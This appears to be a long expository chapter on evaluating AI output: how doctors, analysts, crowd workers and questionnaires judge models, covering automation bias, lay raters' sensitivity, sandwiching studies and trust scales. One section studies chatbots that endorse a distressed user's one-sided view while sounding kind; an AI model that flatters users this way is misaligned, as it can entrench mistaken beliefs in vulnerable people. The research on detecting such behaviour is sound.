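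An AI researcher is more likely than a clinician to notice the graph's main weakness, which is that it shows when the predicted risk was high but not why. In one high-risk stretch, Hanne and a colleague noticed a clenched fist. She said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw, but something else in those seconds might have raised the predicted risk. A researcher could test this by hiding the hand and running the model on the video again. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that the graph may give clinicians an illusion of understanding. Their study covered only nine infants and looked at trust, so it can't show whether the graph improved diagnoses.

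### Analysts and AI-generated images

Professional experience doesn't necessarily teach people how AI fails. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Each analyst judged whether 40 images were real or AI-generated, took a 30-minute lesson, and then judged 40 more. The lesson used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to show typical faults, such as deformed hands, plastic-looking skin, garbled text and inconsistent shadows. Some analysts saw image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the rest saw them in the opposite order.

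Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72 per cent, mainly because analysts got better at recognising real photographs. But the coefficients in their statistical model imply a smaller gain, mostly on the AI-generated images.

| Per cent correct, before and after the lesson | Analysts who saw set A first | Analysts who saw set B first | Average gain |
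|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72 to 73 | 68 to 78 | 5.5 |
| Real photographs | 67 to 63 | 61 to 71 | 3 |
| AI-generated images | 78 to 84 | 77 to 87 | 8 |

Everyone took the lesson, so the best estimate of its effect is the average of the two groups' gains, or about 5.5 points. The published figure of 9 is the difference between those gains (10 minus 1), which mostly reflects that set A was easier. The improvement is probably real, because a separate analysis in the paper also found that the analysts became better at telling the two kinds of image apart. But no group went without the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

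Before the lesson, the analysts did no better than the public, who had scored about 75 per cent on the larger collection the images came from. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63 per cent, compared with about 74 per cent for the others. The inexperienced analysts also seemed to gain the most from the lesson, although each of these groups had only about ten people.

So professionals who judge AI without preparation may be no better than anyone else at spotting faults peculiar to AI. This is weak evidence of how well they spot errors in their own subject. The analysts were looking at pictures of people, not intelligence reports, and professional knowledge doesn't help with faults such as the wrong number of fingers.

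### Fluent answers

Researchers have long suspected that good writing sways professional judges. In *LAiW*, an early test of language models on Chinese law, Dai, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked legal experts to choose between models' answers and reference answers. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 85 per cent of the time for legal advice, but only 38 per cent of the time for a court's reasoning. Dai and colleagues thought the experts had favoured good writing in the advice task. But the experts may just have been following instructions, because the criteria for advice were fluency, relevance and comprehensibility, and accuracy was a criterion only for the court's reasoning.

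More recent evidence is also indirect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes doctors trust a model too much, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 195 questions from an online forum, in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a physician's in 78.6 per cent of evaluations. The chatbot's answers were much longer, so it is unclear whether the professionals preferred them for their content, tone or length.

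The obvious way to test whether presentation affects professionals' judgments is to give them the same medical content in plain and polished versions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) doesn't do this, but it helps to separate an answer's quality from its presentation. Physicians compared answers to 620 real clinical questions without knowing which system had written them. The researchers analysed longer and shorter answers separately and randomly chose which physicians would see the citations. Even so, a well-written answer may still differ from a clumsy one in substance.

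### Knowing that AI wrote it

An AI label can also make professionals judge a text more harshly. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers rated legal documents labelled as AI-generated lower than documents labelled as human work. They criticised the language more than the correctness.

The human label may have raised the ratings, rather than the AI label lowering them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment that wasn't specific to professionals, included a group who saw no label. The average overall rating was 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with no label. The AI label therefore didn't measurably lower ratings in that experiment, although lawyers may react differently.

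The simplest remedy is to hide the source, as law professors have done when grading legal answers. Judges may still try to guess it, but they are often wrong. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read discussions of difficult cases, half written by an AI system and half by doctors for a medical journal. They named the source correctly only 26 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. They also rated the AI's discussions higher, so perhaps they assumed that the better discussions were by humans.

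*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which health professionals made a different mistake. They correctly identified the source of 73 per cent of the AI's messages to patients, but only 50 per cent of the doctors' messages. Researchers who hide the source should therefore also ask judges to guess it, and check whether the guesses correlate with the scores.

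### Seeing the AI's suggestion first

There is much stronger evidence that a wrong AI suggestion can mislead professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 per cent with right suggestions to 45.5 per cent with wrong ones.

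Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent of them consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect the other three cases, scores on the flawed ones fell by about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

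Doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can still abandon it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But when the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and some of the model's errors may have been more convincing for other reasons.

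Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who gave their own first. The two groups scored 85 and 82 per cent respectively, which was not a significant difference. But the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors, so following it was usually a good idea, and the result is only weak evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

All of these experiments asked doctors to make a medical judgement with AI's help rather than mark the AI's answer. But a doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis would presumably also mark it as correct, so it makes sense for judges to write down their own answer, or at least its main points, before they read the model's.

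### What a short briefing can repair

A briefing can teach professionals to recognise particular faults, as the analysts' lesson probably did, and help them read unfamiliar output. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians had a brief introduction to an explanation method before a pilot study, and the researchers thought it helped them understand the results. But clinicians in the project's workshops said the charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, and a briefing won't fix that because the fault is in the charts.

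The benefits may not last. Kamali and colleagues tested the analysts straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The lesson also used images from 2024, and newer image generators may not make the same mistakes.

Nor can a briefing reveal faults that show up only across many runs, so researchers still have to test for those.

Warnings about individual answers may do more than general advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval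 1.4 to 13.9). Because it saw both, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light. The light can also mislead. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

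## What can lay raters judge, and what do they miss?

A physician who sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis at least has the training to doubt it. A lay rater has only the reply and what they already know. That is enough for some judgements, but in others lay raters can miss a fault even after researchers tell them what to look for, as with chatbots that comfort people.

### Comfort and agreement

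Suppose a man tells a chatbot that a friend cancelled dinner at the last minute, and that this proves she doesn't care about him. The chatbot can comfort him, suggest another explanation, agree that she doesn't care, or do all three in one reply. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, call these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing.

The rubric splits each of three behaviours into three parts. Soothing means treating his feelings as understandable, calming him down, or affirming his worth. Reframing means offering a different interpretation, explaining a general psychological pattern, or challenging his view of who is to blame. Endorsing means stating his guess about her motives as fact, joining in his moral judgement of her, or intensifying his emotions. On stating a guess as fact, "They clearly don't respect you" scores three out of four, while "So from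 where you're standing, it felt deliberate" scores one because it presents the idea as his view.

Endorsing isn't always a fault, since the friend may have treated him badly. But the chatbot has heard only one side, and it could strengthen a mistaken belief while sounding kind. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether this harmed anyone.

In one study, GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts three times each: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges scored the replies. Both personas soothed more than the plain version, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the opposite. Within endorsing, the personas differed most in how often they stated guesses about motives or the future as fact. The friend's rate was 13 percentage points higher than the therapist's.

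Two annotators from a university counselling programme then scored 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had written them. Another 94 adults, hired through the research website Prolific, each read one post with its three replies and rated them using a version of the same rubric adapted for lay readers. Each reply got about three lay ratings, and the majority rating was taken as the lay verdict.

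Raters can miss a behaviour that is present or report one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of real cases they catch, and specificity is the share of non-cases they correctly leave unmarked. Chi and colleagues counted a case as real if both trained annotators marked the behaviour as present, and as a non-case if both marked it absent.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
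| Kappa between the trained annotators | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| ICC for individual lay raters | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity of the lay majority | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Specificity of the lay majority | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The lay majority missed 40 per cent of the endorsements, although the rubric had a direct question about them. It also saw soothing in 41 per cent of the cases where neither annotator did. But replies without soothing were rare, so the second figure may come from very few cases.

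The 60 per cent figure is also imprecise. It is based on 18 of 30 instances, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 42 to 75 per cent, and one reply could supply up to three instances because endorsement has three parts. The annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement, so the 30 instances are the ones clear enough for both to see. Lay raters might well do worse on subtler ones.

The AI judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the lay raters did. On endorsement, their kappas with the annotators' average score were 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.41 for the average lay score. But the AI judges had the full rubric, with an example for every score, so some of their advantage may come from better instructions.

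Lay raters also found the personas about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the plain version averaged 2.73, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings of this kind don't capture endorsement. That is plausible, but the averages are weak evidence for it because the personas didn't differ much in how often they stated a guess as fact. Even if doing so changed a reader's rating by a whole point, a 13-percentage-point gap between personas would move the average by only 0.13. Comparing the helpfulness ratings of replies that endorsed with those of replies that didn't would be more informative.

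### A total that looks right

A sensitivity of 60 per cent can be hard to notice in practice, because false alarms can offset missed cases in the total. Suppose a company pays lay raters to check 1,000 replies, of which 300 endorse the user's view, and the raters do as well as the majority in this study. They catch 60 per cent of the 300, or 180, and miss 120. They also wrongly flag 14 per cent of the other 700, or 98, so they report 278 endorsements in total. A manager who knew that the true number was about 300 would think the ratings were nearly perfect.

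Suppose that after the company retrains the model, only 50 replies in 1,000 endorse. The raters catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 14 per cent of the other 950, which is 133. They report 163 endorsements, more than three times the real number, and fewer than one flag in five is correct. The reported total has fallen by less than half, although the real number is a sixth of what it was.

If the company knew the raters' sensitivity and specificity, it could correct the total:

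true rate = (flagged rate − 0.14) / (0.60 − 0.14)

For the first batch this gives (0.278 − 0.14) / 0.46, or 30 per cent, which is correct. But the correction can't identify the 120 replies the raters missed. It also depends heavily on the sensitivity estimate of 60 per cent, which is uncertain. The same 278 flags would imply about 230 endorsements if the sensitivity were 75 per cent, and about 490 if it were 42 per cent.

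The same errors make two systems look more alike than they are. At these rates, the flags show only 46 per cent of any real difference, so the 13-point gap between friend and therapist would look like about 6 points.

Counting a reply as flagged when any one of three raters flags it would catch more of the replies that endorse. If the raters work independently and are equally accurate, sensitivity rises to about 92 per cent, but the three together wrongly flag about 55 per cent of the replies that don't endorse. In the first batch, a professional who checked every flagged reply would have to read about 660 of the 1,000, which saves only about a third of the work.

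### Crowd workers

Researchers have argued about lay raters since websites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it easy to hire people by the task. According to a survey by Gehrmann and colleagues, Snow and colleagues claimed in 2008 that a few crowd workers could replace one expert, but later results were less encouraging. Gillick and Liu found in 2010 that crowd workers were better at judging a summary's language than its content. The crowd workers' scores for language and overall quality were also much more closely correlated than the experts' scores. Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that crowd workers were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content.

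Judging a text by its writing worked better when software wrote badly, because clumsy text often had poor content too. Current models write fluently whether or not they are right, so lay raters can learn little about a text's accuracy from how well it is written.

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) gave people summaries of science-fiction stories and asked whether the story supported a highlighted clause. They had planted an error, such as the wrong name or an added "not", in half the clauses. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would score 50, with a kappa of only 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

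These results probably have more to do with care than with expertise. Raters don't need special training to see that a summary has swapped two characters, but they do need to read the story, which ran to about 5,000 words. Krishna and colleagues had interviewed the freelancers and paid them at least $15 an hour. Gehrmann and colleagues consider it unclear how many of the crowd workers' failings would disappear under better conditions. They cite a review in which over a quarter of studies on Mechanical Turk had flawed, vague or insufficient instructions, and workers said that 35 per cent of the people hiring them paid badly.

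### Where lay people keep up with experts

Lay people have matched experts on at least one medical task. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers 975 sentences from medical abstracts, each with two terms highlighted, such as a drug and a disease. The workers chose the relation between the terms from a list that included "treats" and "causes". Medical students served as the experts and did a similar task.

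The researchers scored the crowd workers and the students with F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of real cases the judge finds. With fifteen workers per sentence, the crowd scored 0.908 and cost two-thirds as much as the students, who scored 0.895. The difference in scores was not significant. A single worker scored 0.346.

The crowd's score also depended on how the researchers combined the answers. A simple majority vote scored 0.847 because it missed 22 per cent of the relations. A second method, which measured how strongly the workers favoured each answer over the others, scored higher and missed only 4 per cent. But Dumitrache and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the second method its best score on the same sentences they used to test it. When the crowd and the student disagreed, one of the researchers decided who was right.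 When the researchers scored the crowd against the students' answers instead, the majority vote did about as well as the second method.

Even so, it makes sense that lay people did well. They had to say what a sentence claimed, not whether the claim was true, so careful readers had most of what they needed in the text.

Lay raters can also make some judgements about therapy. A reflection is a therapist's restatement of what a client has said, such as "You sound angry that your mother read your diary." In *Are Experts Needed?*, Wu, Balloccu and colleagues (2023) asked therapists and lay people whether reflections from language models and real therapists were coherent and consistent with the conversation. They report that both groups were reliable.

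However, lay ratings became less useful as the models improved. *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (Reiter, 2023) reports that their correlation with the therapists' ratings was 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, but only 0.44 for those by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter, who co-wrote the original study, suggests that GPT-3's faults were subtler or that its fluency misled people. GPT-3's reflections may also have varied less in quality, which lowers a correlation just as it lowers an ICC. Whatever the reason, lay ratings would help less in telling which of two good replies was better.

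Raters also gave the same reflections from real therapists lower scores when they appeared alongside GPT-3's than alongside GPT-2's. The effect was considerably stronger among lay people. A company therefore can't safely compare this year's lay scores with last year's, because raters may have become stricter as the competing outputs improved.

In some fields, experts differ in the standards they use. Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment*, had three climate scientists, three journalists and two lay groups rate the credibility of 50 articles about climate and the environment. The average rating from about 15 lay raters correlated at 0.87 with the journalists' ratings but only 0.72 with the scientists', and adding ten more lay raters didn't bring the average closer to the scientists' ratings.

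The journalists' own correlation with the scientists was just 0.77, so the crowd's result may not simply be a failure to match the scientists. When they explained their ratings, the scientists stressed accuracy and evidence, while the journalists stressed the publication's reputation. The crowd may have resembled the journalists because a lay reader can recognise a respected newspaper more easily than a weak argument about ocean temperatures.

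In the same study, lay raters who weren't Democrats disagreed with both groups of experts more than Democrats did, so a crowd with different politics could have produced different scores. Humans wrote the articles, but the same problem could arise when lay raters judge a chatbot's answers about climate change.

### Understanding and acting

As in the blood-thinner case, the person who has to act on a reply should judge whether it is usable. Medical instructions are usable if they lead the patient to do the right thing.

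Testing whether a patient understood her instructions is safer than asking her. The woman switching blood thinners might sincerely say that she understood, or give the instructions full marks on a satisfaction scale, and still plan to take both drugs tonight. A researcher could give her the corrected instructions and ask when she will take her first apixaban tablet. If she says "tomorrow morning" instead of "when the clinic tells me my INR is low enough", the instructions have failed, even if every word is accurate. This test needs a pharmacist to supply the right answer, but only the patient can show whether the instructions lead her to it.

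Lay raters should also resemble the people who will use the system. A 30-year-old crowd worker who reads instructions on a screen all day is a poor substitute for an 82-year-old patient. Similarly, the lay raters in the emotional-support study read replies to strangers' problems. Someone in distress might have found the friend's replies far more comforting than the raters did, or noticed that the therapist's replies sounded scripted.

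The man with the cancelled dinner is the best judge of whether a reply comforted him that evening, but he is less able to judge whether it was good for him, because a reply that agrees with him may feel the most comforting. To learn whether such replies do people good, researchers would have to follow people like him over weeks and see, for example, whether they made up with their friends.

### Sandwiching

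Lay people might catch more if an AI system helped them. Researchers test this with a design called sandwiching, in which the model sits between a lay person who knows less about the subject and an expert who can judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that the lay person supervises the model with the help being tested, and researchers measure how far the result falls short of what an expert supervisor would achieve. In that paper's version, people who know little about software guide a model as it writes a product plan, and an expert evaluation measures how closely the plan matches what those people wanted.

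The expert grades the results of the experiment but does not help the lay people supervise the model. If the expert finds that they supervise it well, researchers have some reason to trust the same method when no expert is available or when the model knows more than any expert.

In an encouraging early trial, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

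Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 192 lay people and questions too specialised for most of them. Each person answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone first, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

Participants scored 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent with the model's help. The model alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better to accept its first answer every time. The model's first answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants still reached the correct one in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, though, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so participants didn't catch the error themselves. They also rejected about 100 correct answers.

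Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, which wasn't a reliable overall improvement. But they did better when the model's first answer was wrong, which is when supervision matters most. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

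Both models are now very old, and Recchia and colleagues scored people against known answers rather than asking experts to judge their work. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but lay people would know fewer things that it didn't, and its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had more success by giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. They took 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini and asked crowd workers whether each was accurate. Individual workers were right 75.1 per cent of the time, a majority vote of workers 80.6 per cent, and an AI judge with a search engine 87.7 per cent.

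The AI judge answered each question 50 times, and the researchers treated the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62 per cent or less, the AI judge was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the crowd 71.3 per cent. Using the crowd's verdict on those sentences and the AI judge's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the crowd could also see the search results and quotations the AI judge had found, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

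Crowd workers did no better when they also saw the AI judge's verdict, explanation and confidence, because they relied on the judge too much, as the doctors had when shown planted errors. The search results gave workers something to check without giving them a conclusion.

The study took its correct answers from other, more careful human raters rather than from experts in each subject, so it wasn't quite a sandwich. If a sentence about kidney disease misled both groups, the study would have counted the workers' wrong answer as correct. As the workers got better at the task, the search results stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate. A company that tested an assistant only on new raters could keep using it after it had started to make experienced raters less accurate.

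## Can a questionnaire for people without AI training measure an AI system?

Jain and colleagues could mark each crowd worker's verdict right or wrong. When a nurse answers "strongly agree" to "I trust this system", researchers have no correct answer to compare hers with. Yet a hospital might buy the system partly because forty nurses gave the same answer. Whether it makes sense to rely on those answers depends on what the nurses could know about the system and whether anyone has compared similar answers with what happens when people use it.

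### What an item can ask for

The safest questionnaire items ask people to report their own experience, such as "I understood the explanation", because nobody is better placed to answer them. But a report of understanding isn't proof of it, because people tend to overestimate how well they understand things, as Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

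An item can also ask for a judgement that the respondent's training covers. For example, a questionnaire for pharmacists can ask whether a dose is safe for a particular patient. The same item would be useless on the patient's form because the patient lacks the training to answer it. The pharmacist may be wrong, but a colleague can check her answer.

Items like "The model is reliable" are a problem because respondents may not have seen enough to judge. A pharmacist who has read ten replies doesn't know how the model does on the next thousand, but she will probably still tick one of the form's five boxes. Her answer may reflect how the ten replies sounded, or what she thinks of AI in general.

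Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues collected the questions put to users in 82 studies of explainable AI in healthcare, and several have this fault. One asked whether a system "distinguishes normal and tumor brain images successfully". Another was "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?", which a doctor can't know without seeing the correct grades. A third asked which explanation method ran fastest, which the researchers could have measured more accurately by timing the methods.

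Researchers can rewrite the brain-tumour item so that a radiologist can answer it. She looks at one scan and answers "Does this scan show a tumour?" Then she sees the system's answer and replies yes, no or can't tell to "Would you act on this answer for this patient?" She repeats this for forty scans whose diagnoses later tests have confirmed. The researchers then count how often the system was right and how often she would have acted on a wrong answer. She judges only scans, which is her job, and doesn't have to estimate a success rate from memory.

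### From answers to a measurement

Even sensible items need checking before anyone relies on the scores. If a clinic wants to know whether an AI system's instructions are clear to patients, someone has to make sure the items cover what "clear" means here, usually by asking patients and pharmacists to read a draft and point out gaps. A form with five items about wording and none about which tablets to take tonight would miss the problem the patient had in the blood-thinner case.

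Also, if three items all measure clarity, a patient who gives one a high score should give the others high scores too. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this consistency. In this invented example, five patients read the same reply and rate three statements from 1 to 5.

| Patient | "The wording was clear" | "I understood it" | "I knew what to do next" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
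| B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 13.5 |

The three item variances add up to 5.3. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the total scores would also be about 5.3, and alpha would be about 0. The variance of the total scores is 13.5 because patients who gave one item a high score tended to give the others high scores too.

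alpha = 3/2 × (1 − 5.3/13.5) = 0.91

The 3/2 is the number of items (3) divided by one less than that (2), which makes the highest possible alpha 1. Many researchers accept an alpha above 0.7.

A questionnaire can get a high alpha just by having many items. If every pair of items has a correlation of only 0.3, three items give an alpha of about 0.56, but ten give 0.81. Items that repeat each other also raise alpha. One study in the healthcare review had seven items about whether users understood an AI system for radiology, including "The logic of RadiologyAI was clear to me" and "I could easily understand the reasoning process of RadiologyAI". Almost anyone who agrees with one will agree with the other, so the extra items raise alpha but add little information.

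A more serious limitation of the 0.91 in the table is that all five patients read the same reply, so the spread in their totals comes entirely from differences between patients. The form separates people who found the reply clear from people who didn't, but nobody has yet shown that it can tell a clear reply from a confusing one, which is what the clinic wants to know.

That requires several replies or systems, and some agreement among respondents about which are better. Patients can honestly report different experiences of the same reply, so their disagreement isn't a mistake, as it may be when two pharmacists disagree about a dose. But if one group of twenty patients scores system A higher and the next twenty favour system B, the clinic doesn't know which to buy. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) shows how much of the variation in scores comes from the systems.

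Finally, the scores should predict something outside the questionnaire, such as whether patients take the right tablet on the right day or how many of the system's errors a doctor catches. A questionnaire can pass every other check and fail this one. Suppose patients compare the original blood-thinner reply with a correct one, which is longer because it explains the INR test. They might all rate the original clearer on every item, and the items might cover clarity fully. The original reply would still be dangerous to follow, and adding items wouldn't help because none of the patients could spot the error.

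Researchers sometimes skip this check. *How Can Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Trust and Transparency in Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that people who said they knew more about explainable AI also trusted AI-aided decisions more (a correlation of 0.48), and that people who were more confident in AI diagnoses found them more useful (0.60). The paper concludes that awareness of how AI reasons increases trust. But each correlation compares two answers from the same person on the same form. Someone who likes AI would agree with all the items, and the correlations don't measure whether the trust was deserved.

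### Ready-made scales

Researchers can use an existing questionnaire instead of writing their own. The System Usability Scale, which John Brooke published in 1996, has ten statements about how easy a product is to use. In 2008, Bangor, Kortum and Miller analyzed more than 2,000 completed forms and found a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of 0.91. The scale is a well-tested measure of usability, but Brooke didn't write it for AI, and it doesn't measure whether a chatbot's answers, such as the dose it recommends, are correct.

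The Technology Acceptance Model includes scales for how useful and how easy to use people find software. When Fred Davis introduced them in 1989, he found alphas of 0.98 and 0.94, and a correlation of 0.63 between perceived usefulness and how much people said they used the software. The correlation is evidence that perceived usefulness predicts use, although use was self-reported. A hospital could reasonably use these scales to guess whether doctors will use a new tool, but not whether using it will help their patients.

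Other questionnaires assess explanations. *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (Barbu, Domnich and colleagues, 2025) describes two by Hoffman and colleagues: an Explanation Satisfaction Scale for users and an Explanation Goodness Checklist for researchers. Separate forms make sense because a researcher can examine properties of an explanation that a user can't see.

The System Causability Scale, which is also for rating explanations, has ten items, each answered on a five-point scale. For one item, "I did not need support to understand the explanations", users only have to report their own experience. Another is about whether "the data included all relevant known causal factors with sufficient precision and granularity". A clinician may know which causes matter, but not what data the model used. When Holzinger and colleagues introduced the scale, they demonstrated it with one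 physician's ratings, which show how to fill it in but do little to validate it.

Another problem with trust scales is that more trust isn't always better. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) distinguishes reliance, which is based on past performance, from trust, which involves knowingly accepting a risk. It criticises evaluations that equate trust with satisfaction or with finding an explanation plausible. High trust is harmful if the system is often wrong, so a high trust score means little without a measure of the system's accuracy.

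Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues say that very few studies of how people use computers test whether a question measures what its writers intended. Established scales are therefore a better starting point for medical AI than a new questionnaire, but their record of measuring usability or adoption doesn't show that they can measure safety.

### What healthcare researchers ask

Most researchers in the 82 studies wrote their own questionnaires, and almost none reused questions from an earlier study. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give no exact count overall, but they report that of the 20 studies that assessed mental effort, only five used NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, while nine used tailored ones. Some researchers who used an established scale reported the answers to each question but not the combined score. These practices make it very hard to compare ratings across systems.

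Understanding was the most common topic, with 33 studies, followed by trust with about 30. Satisfaction appeared in only 11. Of the studies on understanding, 17 relied only on users' own reports, and just two used a questionnaire to test users' beliefs about how the model worked. Only 23 of the 82 studies measured how well people did the task with the system. The other 59 provide no way to check whether good ratings went with good decisions.

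Of the 41 studies that used only quantitative methods, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. If 16 people's ratings on a five-point scale average 3.8, with a standard deviation of one point, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.3 to 4.3, or from lukewarm to enthusiastic. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend that researchers who can find only a few clinicians interview them thoroughly instead, which seems right.

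The review covers papers published up to May 2024, and only four of the systems worked with text. Questionnaires about chatbots may be better, but we can't tell from this review.

### Thirty-two clinicians and four explanations

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 US clinicians, 25 of them nurses. The survey concerned a model that reads an intensive-care patient's admission notes and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. The clinicians saw its predictions with four kinds of explanation:

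- LIME, a method that changes or removes words in the notes and highlights the ones that affect the prediction most.
- Attention highlights, which mark the words that carried the most weight inside the model.
- The notes of three similar patients who had the predicted outcome.
- A short text by GPT-4 with three reasons for the prediction and three against.

Fifteen clinicians liked GPT-4's text best and 12 chose LIME. Nobody chose the attention highlights, and 21 people complained that the highlighted words, which included "of" and "with", had little to do with the outcome. Nobody gave GPT-4's text a negative rating on whether it was understandable or reasonable.

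However, GPT-4 had only the notes and the prediction, not the internals of the model that made it. It wrote sensible reasons why such a patient might live or die, but these could be quite different from what led the model to its prediction. Only the attention highlights drew directly on the model's internals, and they may have been misleading too. The survey therefore doesn't show that clinicians preferred a less accurate explanation, but their ratings couldn't have shown which explanation was accurate.

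The ratings also couldn't show how well the model predicted. Its overall score on test patients was equivalent to about 88 per cent accuracy. About 90 per cent of those patients survived, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right slightly more often. A model like this can still be useful if it finds some of the patients who are likely to die, but asking people whether its explanations are reasonable doesn't measure how many it finds.

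Hou and Wang's survey is useful for learning what clinicians prefer, which was its purpose. It didn't test whether clinicians catch errors, because Hou and Wang had removed examples with obviously wrong or irrelevant information. Clinicians found the strength of LIME's shading helpful, for instance. They also said that seeing similar patients increased their trust more than highlighted words did, yet it was the method they least wanted in a real clinic. Self-reported trust and self-reported preference can therefore differ, and a survey that asked about only one would not have shown this.

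### When people prefer the worse tool

Testing a questionnaire directly requires both ratings and performance data from the same people. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to decide whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients in each of 24 photographed meals. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each meal and was wrong on six.

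Sixty-five of the participants saw two kinds of explanation, each for half the meals. One was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The other was four photos of meals the AI had identified as similar.

| | Ingredient list | Similar photos |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
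| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught more errors with the photos. In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photos could see the difference. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list of ingredients took more effort, so people just accepted the recommendation. They may also have thought that an AI that could name ingredients must be competent.

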